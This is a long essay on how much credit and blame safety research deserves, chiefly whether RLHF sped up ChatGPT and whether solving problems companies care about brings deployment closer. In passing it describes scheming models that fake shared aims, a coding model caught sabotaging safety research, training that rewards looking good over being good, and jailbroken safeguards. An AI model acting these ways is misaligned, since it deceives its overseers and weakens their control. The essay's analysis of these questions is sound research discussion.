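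He conceded that most of the benefits he claimed aren't real if learning from human judgments can't work for powerful AI at all. He also said in the comments that the best argument against his impact was about timing. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected debate to become interesting with a fairly small model, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. He could have worked on something else while other people built RLHF. Finishing one step of research early is worth much less if the next step has to wait for bigger models.

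### Whether anyone else would have built it

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered commercially. He thought it was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also denied that others were bound to build it. He said that a year and a half after GPT-3 (it was closer to two and a half), no other lab focused on making AI more capable had its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because many of the same people worked there.

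DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. But this does little to weaken Habryka's argument, since three of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind and Irving had since moved there. Habryka wanted to see a team with no ties to the originators. The closest example is a list in Ouyang and colleagues of other groups that had used human feedback as a reward, but for narrow tasks such as dialogue, translation and story writing, not for a general assistant.

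The lack of an independent discovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method had been public since 2017 and nobody had to rediscover it. Other labs mostly didn't use it, which could mean that they would have been slow to invent it, or that it wasn't very useful until language models improved. The dates fit the second explanation better. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, finished training at the beginning of 2022. OpenAI had a very popular product within a year.

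Christiano thought Schulman was likely to have discovered RLHF next. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman has since confirmed that GPT-3 changed his direction. But he worked at the same company as the originators and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so nobody can observe what he would have done without them.

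Christiano still held this view in October 2023, when he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

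Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He asked how much it left for the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) or the original GPT-3. He said causes like these should explain 100% of the variation in AI investment, "not 100000%". Another reader pointed out that counterfactual impacts can properly add up to more than the total, as when a company needed both its founders. But that doesn't show that $10 billion is the right figure for ChatGPT.

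Habryka then explained his calculation. He estimated total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He thought it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. By these figures, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment, and was "probably happy to agree" with an increase of 2% to 5% in Habryka's broader total.

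One reader thought the total was far too high. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of 100,000 to 200,000 employees. But if the $10 billion stayed the same, a lower total would make ChatGPT look more important. The $10 billion would be 10% of a $100 billion total.

Christiano also corrected his own complaint. When independent causes push investment up or down, their combined effect is estimated by adding the squares of the individual effects and taking the square root. A hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², whereas simply adding the effects would give $1,000 billion. If Habryka's calculation follows the same rule, ChatGPT accounts for at most 2% of the variation due to products, so Habryka's estimate was more modest than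 either of them had thought. The correction depends on the causes being independent, and some on Christiano's list clearly aren't, since GPT-3 would not have existed without OpenAI.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the extra investment would speed up AI. Christiano guessed that investing 2% to 5% more would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Including other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected investment prompted by ChatGPT to go more directly towards human-level AI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. The rest of his estimate came from further investment that the first round would attract, and from a small chance that ChatGPT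 had made the race much worse. After news of ChatGPT's record growth, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

All these weeks are attributed to ChatGPT. If RLHF was responsible for half of them, its share is 4 to 8 weeks on Habryka's original figures. Christiano would attribute much less to RLHF, since he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. In a later footnote, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

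Christiano would have preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. People had been underestimating language models, and he expected them to notice by GPT-4's release at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought $10 billion a year forward by three and a half months, which comes to about $3 billion.

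### Whether a substitute would have served

Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI could have made ChatGPT without RLHF. Two models it sold in 2022 allow a rough comparison. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, the older one, davinci-002, learned by imitating answers that people had written or model-generated answers that people had rated 7 out of 7. The newer one, davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

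Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF to an older one on sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model was more than 30% more accurate. It was also much better at rhyming, though its summaries were 65% longer. Scale had supplied OpenAI's human feedback, so it wasn't a neutral judge, and the models may have differed in ways other than RLHF. Still, software developers can put examples in their prompts and most ordinary people won't, so RLHF seems to have been most helpful to the kind of user who made ChatGPT popular.

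InstructGPT's tests point to another ingredient. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks, FLAN and T0. They compared each result with a GPT-3 that had only imitated their contractors' answers:

| Version of GPT-3 | How often people preferred it to the one that imitated contractors |
|---|---|
| Trained on T0 | 26.8% |
| Trained on FLAN | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT, with RLHF | 73.4% |

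Replacing the public datasets with contractors' answers helped about as much as adding RLHF did. A rival could have made the first gain just by hiring contractors. However, the test questions came from OpenAI's own customers, which favoured its contractors' data.

Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally tested what happens without RLHF. In February 2023 it released a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that was openly hostile to some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Bing showed that the next best method was "economically unviable". Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing badly. Bing kept repeating itself, but davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither used RLHF. Branwen pointed out that, unlike those models, Bing could search the web, so people planted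 pages for it to find.

Schulman's interview further weakens the Bing evidence, because it suggests that a company could use RLHF and still get something a bit like Sydney. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-4 with its existing instruction-following methods, which included reinforcement learning, and that model also gave "pretty unhinged outputs" at times. The chat models behaved more sensibly, partly because the contractors had a clearer idea of how a helpful assistant should behave.

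Habryka's argument is stronger for bad answers than for good ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes how journalists try to make every new corporate chatbot say something offensive, after which the company either withdraws it or promises to do better. RLHF was OpenAI's main defence against this. Even if a method improves the average answer only slightly, it can determine whether a company is willing to release the product.

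When the interviewer asked whether other people could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, Schulman said that one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. Several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have got "pretty close", but doing so would have been "non-trivial". A product like ChatGPT was therefore probably possible without RLHF, though it would have taken longer to make and probably given embarrassing answers more often.

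Evidence from later years is thin. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course, reports that many specialised models do well with supervised training alone, sometimes on only 1,000 to 10,000 good examples. But a specialised model has less to get wrong than a public chatbot. Many developers also train their models on the output of stronger ones, which Interconnects, a newsletter about AI training, called a fundamental part of the process in 2025. If those stronger models learned from human feedback, the models trained on their output depend on RLHF too. Direct preference optimisation, another later method, needs no separate reward model, but it still learns from comparisons between answers, and its inventors derived it from RLHF.

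### Credit and blame

If somebody else would soon have built RLHF, its inventors lose both credit for the safety benefits and blame for the acceleration. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse the harm should, in fairness, also discount the benefits. The same applies when credit is shared using the Shapley value. If one rival could have done the same work later, the inventors keep at least half of both the credit and the blame.

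Habryka suspected that RLHF's defenders had been relying on conflicting claims. He recalled that before ChatGPT, they told him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, and also that it wouldn't matter commercially. Those claims are compatible, since a method can be valuable to safety researchers and of little use to companies, but ChatGPT made the second claim much harder to believe.

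But the two speed-ups could differ in length. One is how much earlier safety researchers had a working method to study, and the other is how much earlier companies had a chatbot people wanted. The table gives both for three invented histories in which Christiano's team never worked on RLHF.

| What happens without the team | Speed-up for safety research | Speed-up for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build RLHF in 2022, once their models are good enough to sell | 5 years | None |
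| Companies release poor chatbots, then build RLHF in late 2023 | 6 years | 1 year |
| Supervised training works well enough, and nobody builds RLHF until 2025 | 8 years | A few months at most |

Christiano believes something close to the first history. He says that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially, and that otherwise people would have done it later, when it mattered. He can therefore consistently claim some credit while denying most of the blame, and he has also argued that doing things sooner matters in general. But much of the five years may have gone unused. If debate and similar methods needed models that nobody had before 2022, the early start mostly provided practice and changed researchers' opinions. If Habryka was also right about Bing, speeding up chatbots may even have mattered more than speeding up this research.

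The two speed-ups also aren't worth the same per week, because a nearer deadline hurts every unfinished safety project. Suppose RLHF is given a credit of only 0.08, like the paper on the busy topic with a fixed five-year deadline, and all the blame for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought that deadline forward by sixteen weeks, the loss across six or seven undiscovered results of the same value would cancel the credit, whereas with one week it would take more than a hundred such results.

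Christiano thinks some of the time lost when AI development speeds up is regained later. In the 2023 interview, he estimated that if AI development slowed by a year now, half to two thirds of that year would be lost again later, as people caught up on easy improvements. ChatGPT also got governments to start preparing. He still thought the extra publicity had probably done more harm than good, but much less harm than speeding up all AI development by the same amount.

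## Other effects of working on problems that companies want solved

Critics of RLHF argue that it makes AI easier to sell and so brings dangerous systems closer. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, extended this argument to work on any safety problem that companies or governments want solved before a system is released.

### Removing a reason to wait

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow one to be deployed, while the problem looks unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders and policymakers may well allow deployment before they are solved. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes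 that for people worried about existential risk, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value".

In the credit formulas, a paper's result had to come before a deadline that would arrive whether or not anyone had the result. If Dai is right, the deadline for a legible problem doesn't arrive until the problem is solved. The solution can't come too late, so finding it sooner prevents no catastrophe, and the paper gets no credit for preventing one, even if nobody else could have written it.

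Suppose leaders can see three unsolved problems, which researchers will solve in two, three and four years, and the leaders will deploy as soon as all three are solved. Publishing the first solution a year early doesn't change the deployment date, because two problems remain, but publishing the last one a year early moves deployment from year four to year three. If there is also a hidden problem that researchers are as slow to solve as the quiet topic, the earlier deployment lowers the chance that somebody solves it beforehand from 18% to 14%.

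Replaceability usually counts against a paper, but here it limits the harm the paper can do by speeding up deployment. If another group would have published the last solution needed for deployment a year later, the paper brings deployment forward by at most a year. If nobody else would have found it for a decade, the world could lose up to ten years of preparation.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists some hidden problems. AI might give people so much power that it corrupts their values, or it might manipulate them without anyone intending it to. Machines might also remain poor at philosophy while they improve at everything else. But one item on the list weakens the case against legible work. Dai suspects that because AI could go wrong in so many ways, a short pause would achieve surprisingly little compared with a long one. If so, a replaceable paper that shortens a pause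 by a few months does little harm, unless the pause would otherwise have been long.

Dai recommends making hidden problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them because leaders will then wait for a solution. The idea came from trying to explain why Dai felt uneasy about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, despite having often said that more philosophers should work on it. A commenter pointed out that someone inside Anthropic could make hidden problems legible to its employees. Dai agreed and hoped Carlsmith would do more of that.

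### Whether leaders would wait

An earlier essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, shares Dai's premise. It predicts that society's response to very capable AI will be clumsy but intense, and will put "serious sand into the gears on deployment" unless developers have a convincing solution to alignment.

Several of Dai's readers doubted this. One didn't see "big-shots moving to halt AI development", although alignment problems plainly remained unsolved. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another reader thought, with the right incentives, "people can be amazing at not noticing or understanding obvious understandable problems". A third compared AI models to web services, which companies release early because users will find the bugs and an update can fix them.

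Dai replied that the argument still works with "legible" problems replaced by those that would actually stop a release. Dai's examples of what would stop most companies were a model that says it wants to make humans extinct and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. A critic thought even this list was too generous to the companies, since people could already jailbreak most models into helping with terrorism. The UK's AI Security Institute has since broken the safeguards of every system it tested, and companies sold many of those systems anyway.

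Leaders therefore seem to wait until a problem looks manageable, which can be well before it is solved. Research that improves a solution beyond what they would have required makes the released system safer without making the release earlier.

The same critic discussed scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to act against them. Gathering evidence of scheming seemed clearly good to the critic, but solving it might be harmful. If scheming later became obvious enough to stop companies from releasing models, a ready solution would let them continue. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that companies probably wouldn't pause for long over scheming, and that replacing scheming models with honest ones would be worth much more than a temporary pause. That seems right unless the pause would be long or people would use it to solve a worse problem.

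A further objection concerned Carlsmith's new job, which included work on the model spec, a document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. The objector thought Anthropic would never slow down just because its spec was mediocre, and that without Carlsmith, the spec would be worse and "dangerously capable AI happens just as fast". So a problem can be easy for leaders to understand and useful to solve without affecting the release date. The objector also thought the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems in experiments. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems that were equally tractable, but problems usually become easier to work on as they become easier to see.

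Some problems are also only partly legible, and one reader suggested that trying to solve them is "probably a good way to help them get more legible". Failed attempts can help too. Another reader pointed out that when attacks on AI models keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the published results are an argument for more cautious policy. A paper can therefore delay a release by showing that a problem companies want solved is harder than they thought.

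Solving some legible problems may also be a step towards solving hidden ones. Dai restates part of Christiano's defence of RLHF in this way: "it's worth working on something like RLHF to build up the necessary knowledge". Dai would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. If another group would have taken the same step a year later, a paper that takes it can bring forward the solution to the hidden problem by at most a year.

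One commenter thought the disagreement was mostly about what leaders will notice on their own. Researchers who work on today's models tend to expect the important problems to become obvious as AI gets more capable, so they want solutions ready by then, in line with Shlegeris's rule. Dai doubts that leaders will ever notice some of the philosophical problems without help.

### Earlier versions of the argument

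Dai asked readers for earlier statements of the argument and was surprised when nobody supplied one, because it seemed so simple. At least one existed, so the argument is an example of multiple discovery. Critch wrote in 2020 that progress in alignment hastens the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on international treaties about them. This was one reason he gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a longer report that Critch co-wrote that year raises the same worry, that solving the problems of one person using one AI system could speed up deployment before anyone knows how to manage many systems serving many people.

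In Critch's version, leaders could fully understand that the world needs a treaty and still release their products first, because no single company can sign one. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he went further and argued that nobody can tell whether any purely technical research will help or harm humanity unless they have a model of how people will use it. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025), Casper also warned the leading companies and their allies that progress on alignment brings powerful AI closer.

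A reader of Critch's 2020 post objected that companies would deploy AI with "slipshod alignment" if nothing better existed. Passing an internal review and avoiding lawsuits is a much lower standard than not ending the world. If companies only meet the lower standard, better alignment research could still prevent a disaster, even if it also leads them to release a little sooner.

### Making hidden problems worse

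John Wentworth, who had advised researchers to pursue discoveries that nobody else was close to making, said that Dai's argument was similar to his own view but that he worried less about lost time. He thought that people who solve legible problems often do so in ways that make the hidden ones "actively worse", and gave RLHF as his main example.

Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that a straightforward improvement is bad because other people will respond to it badly. Another participant answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought that case relied less on other people's mistakes, because the researchers are building the dangerous system themselves.

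His complaint about RLHF is also more direct than Dai's. People reward the answers they like, including those with mistakes they can't spot. A critic of a related research proposal expected such training to produce "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Customers would have less to complain about in a model trained this way, but its remaining faults would be harder to find.

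If a company would have published the same method a year later, the original paper made the method's faults appear a year sooner. The harm lasts longer if the early paper makes its method standard and companies never try a safer one. This may have happened with RLHF, but there is too little evidence about what companies would have used instead to show that it did.

### Gradual and sudden failures

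An essay on the EA Forum argues that the effect of safety research depends on how AI systems fail. Companies hold back a powerful system either because it may be unprofitable, as a cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies would be, or because they fear that it may kill them too. Neither reason makes them as cautious as they should be, because most of the loss from human extinction would fall on other people, including everyone who would have lived later.

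Suppose a company will release a system once the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. The chance is now 8%, so the company waits. Safety research then reduces it to 4%, and the company releases the system. The research has made the system safer, but it has also exposed the world to a 4% risk that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for the time being. If the company had been willing to accept a 10% risk, it would have released the system even without the research, and the same research would have halved the risk.

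If failures are gradual, weaker systems show milder versions of the faults that would make later systems dangerous. Fixing those faults reduces the harm at every stage, and a company that hasn't fixed them gets some warning. If failures are sudden, a system may seem safe until it acquires a new ability, such as recognising when it is being trained. Research on the visible faults of earlier systems then keeps products profitable and companies confident, but may do very little about the fault that causes the sudden failure.

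The difficulty of the problem also matters. If failure is sudden and the problem is very hard, one more paper hardly changes the chance of a solution, though it may still help sell the product. A paper is most valuable when researchers are close to a solution but might not reach it.

OpenAI has said that it once expected a sudden change and now expects a gradual one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's description of the first human-level AI as "just one point along a series of systems". OpenAI concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company has an interest in believing this because it is a reason to keep releasing products. But the claim has some independent support from models that misbehave while they are still too weak to do much harm, such as the coding model that Anthropic caught sabotaging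 safety research. These cases show that some failures give warning, but tests would not have revealed any that don't.

According to the EA Forum essay, companies are less likely to do highly theoretical research because its benefits are spread across the whole industry. An outsider's theoretical paper is therefore harder to replace, so its effect, good or bad, is larger. In the worst case, the paper provides the last result a company needs to sell a dangerous system, and the company would not have found that result itself.

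If a company would have done the work itself within a year, a paper that does it first lowers risk for about a year and brings the release forward by about as long. The company can also reassign the staff who would have done the work to making its models more capable, a harm that arises only because the work is replaceable.

### Making regulation harder to refuse

Safety research can also help people who want to regulate AI. Critch uses the term "governance demands" for social and political pressure on developers, such as a demand that AI treat people fairly or not cause human extinction. Lawmakers are reluctant to require what looks technically impossible. If the necessary method is ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim that nobody could comply. That claim is harder to believe if the method is one year away, and if the method already exists, a single company can disprove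 the claim by adopting it.

Critch thinks the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety is to anticipate what the public will demand over the next ten to thirty years and start publishing solutions early. He also warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete those solutions are, because exaggeration would make it harder for people to trust any claim about what is feasible.

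A commenter who used to work for a medical equipment company doubted that missing methods were the main obstacle. Makers of such equipment have to document every stage of development, and regulators can inspect the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could require the same of AI developers without any new computer science. This is a good objection for rules about procedure, but a rule about what the system itself must do, such as never deceiving people into thinking it is human, needs a method for making the system comply.

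Another commenter argued that, by Critch's own reasoning, preference learning and robustness deserved more than the 1 out of 10 he gave each. The commenter expected most public demands to be for AI systems to have some property that is hard to define, such as fairness. To comply, a developer must first train the system to have the property, which is close to what preference learning does, and then ensure it keeps the property in unfamiliar conditions, which is robustness. Even if companies will develop these methods anyway, as Critch might answer, his argument implies that it matters whether the methods exist before lawmakers decide what to require.

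The same paper can thus help a company release a system and help a government regulate it. If regulators would have kept the system off the market until somebody solved the problem, a solution allows its release. If they would have allowed it anyway, a solution lets them set stricter requirements.

Publishing a method a year earlier can have a lasting effect on the law, because governments don't revise laws continuously. Suppose a legislature sets its rules for AI in 2027 and won't revise them until 2034. A method published in time for the 2027 decision could be required for seven years, but if it were published in 2028, it couldn't be required until 2034. If no decision is made during the year gained, publishing earlier makes no difference to the law.

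### Doing the research for a different reason

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, proposed a kind of research that looked a lot like product development. She wanted people to take models that already seemed able to do some task better than humans and get the models to do it as well as possible. GPT-3's training data, for example, included a huge amount of text about illness, and the model could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet. But it was trained to imitate text, so it tended to answer as those strangers would.

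One form of the work, which she called sandwiching, uses a model that is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, researchers first train a coding model with feedback from expert programmers. They then try to get equally good results using only people who can't program, perhaps by giving them AI assistants or dividing the problem among many of them. The experts provide a check on whether the method worked. People will need such methods later, when no human is more capable than the AI and there are no experts to check against.

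Cotra expected readers to object that companies would do this anyway because they want useful products. She answered that most commercial money went into narrow applications or larger models. She guessed that spending on human feedback was at most in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. Little of the human feedback spending went to the hard version of the problem. A company that wanted a good coding model would simply use expert programmers, and it would choose tasks that were easy to train models on rather than instructive ones. It would have no reason to care whether its method would work on a model a hundred times larger.

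Her example of a counterfactual was a 2020 project in which Christiano and his colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. She thought it reasonably likely that, without him, nobody would have published human feedback work of similar scale and quality for another year or so. She counted this in favour of the project, although a strict discount for replaceability would leave it with little credit.

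She thought part of the benefit came from who did the work. An engineer using human feedback to improve Facebook's newsfeed would probably not spend a career looking for the version of the problem that matters for existential risk. Safety researchers who did the same work would learn how to choose and train human judges and combine their ratings, and could discuss the results with theorists. She expected most of these techniques to be developed eventually, but thought having them sooner and in better form would help.

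The practice that safety researchers get from working on a paper still counts as a benefit if a company would have published the same paper a year later, because the company's engineers would have had that practice instead. But the researchers might have gained equally useful experience from another project, so only the difference in value between the two experiences counts.

Cotra also questioned the assumption that extra work is always worth most in the field with the fewest researchers. When almost nobody works on a subject, newcomers have no mentors, project leaders have nobody to hire, and nobody is there to act on results. The value of another researcher may therefore rise as a field grows, and fall only later. In 2021, she thought it was still rising for experimental alignment work. That is much less likely now for the field as a whole, but it could still be true of small topics such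 as control.

Her reply on neglectedness is out of date for ordinary human feedback, which had become the largest category of company safety papers by 2024. It is more accurate for the harder problem. OpenAI's 2023 research on weak supervisors addressed nearly the same question as sandwiching, and the company disbanded the team in 2024.

Cotra was less convincing about the danger of speeding up AI. Total spending on AI was about 100 times spending on this sort of research. She reasoned that for the research to speed up AI by as large a proportion as it sped up alignment, each dollar would have to attract another $100 of investment in AI. She thought this unlikely, though she conceded that exciting demonstrations attract more investment than written arguments. But Habryka later credited RLHF with at least half of the $10 billion effect he attributed to ChatGPT. On his figures, the research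 passed Cotra's threshold unless it cost more than $50 million. On Christiano's much lower estimate of RLHF's effect, it might have fallen short.

### Tests that a company did not design

Companies have good reasons to develop safety tests, including satisfying regulators. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may prefer to develop them itself so it can influence their design. Some of that influence is useful, since the company's engineers know technical details that outsiders can't see. It can also produce tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

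Paying an outside organisation to write the tests solves only part of the problem. Companies pay accountants to audit their finances, and some auditors have been too lenient because they wanted to keep the client. An organisation that sells safety tests has a similar motive to be lenient if developers prefer to hire whoever sets the easiest tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support independent evaluation however much the companies spend on it.

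Lenient tests are especially harmful if Dai is right that leaders hold back a system while a problem looks unsolved to them. A test that is too easy can then make the problem look solved without any progress on it, so leaders stop holding the system back. A stricter test from outside makes the problem look unsolved again. FAR.AI's comparison of what it costs to break different companies' safeguards shows how much outsiders can add, since a company has little reason to publish an embarrassing figure about its own products.

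The number of company researchers working on a problem is a poor guide to how replaceable an outside test is. If the company's own test would be easier to pass, it wouldn't replace the outside test, which keeps most of its value even if the company's would have appeared a month later. If another independent group would have published an equally strict test a year later, the first paper's contribution is making such a test available a year earlier. Without the first paper, a company that releases a new model every three months would release four models that year with only its own tests to check them.

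Outside tests can also do harm by speeding up AI development. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers often have to help it perform as well as it can, for example by giving it internet tools. Delaney and colleagues suggest that METR, a group that tests whether AI systems could copy themselves and operate without human help, may have made it easier for others to build capable agents. Tests also give developers a clear score to improve, which helps them make faster progress. As with other speed-ups, this harm is smaller if someone else would soon have published a similar test.

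### Drawing in other researchers

A paper can also persuade others to take up its topic. RLHF is the obvious example, since many of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about human feedback. Their count can't show how many of those papers would exist without the 2017 paper. Companies had strong commercial reasons to study human feedback, and some of the authors had been worried about existential risk all along.

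The subjects of the papers are slightly better evidence than their number. Some are about how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a model more capable than themselves. Christiano had hoped researchers would move on to that problem once RLHF worked, and it had little immediate commercial value. So the early research may have influenced the direction of some of the later work as well as adding to it, although safety-minded staff might have chosen the problem anyway.

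Critch also gives the safety field partial credit for work on robustness in reinforcement learning, which he judged had been somewhat neglected but was less so by 2020, "partly thanks to AI safety (broadly construed) taking off". He knew the field and otherwise gave robustness research very little credit, but he offered no measurements to support this judgement.

The discovery of emergent misalignment is a clearer case. OpenAI and another group both published explanations of it within four months, and neither would probably have looked for one so soon if nobody had reported the effect.

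If a paper starts this kind of growth, publishing it a year earlier can more than double the work done on its topic before a deadline. Suppose it attracts five researchers in its first year and their number doubles every year after that. By a deadline at the end of year five, they will have done 155 researcher-years of work. If the paper appears a year later, they will have done only 75. Most of this gain disappears if the researchers would soon have started on the topic for other reasons, and the work they would have done elsewhere has to be subtracted.

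A paper may attract people who don't share its authors' aims. Critch said in 2020 that he might become less enthusiastic about interpretability if companies and armed forces came to set its direction. Cotra thought that safety researchers who entered a field before companies rushed in could influence its standards, for instance by getting others to expect methods that work on many tasks and on much larger models. Even a short lead could be enough if it came while researchers were still deciding what counted as good work. Had a company instead published the same method a year later as a way to improve its product, newcomers might have learned the technique without hearing of the safety problem it was meant to solve.
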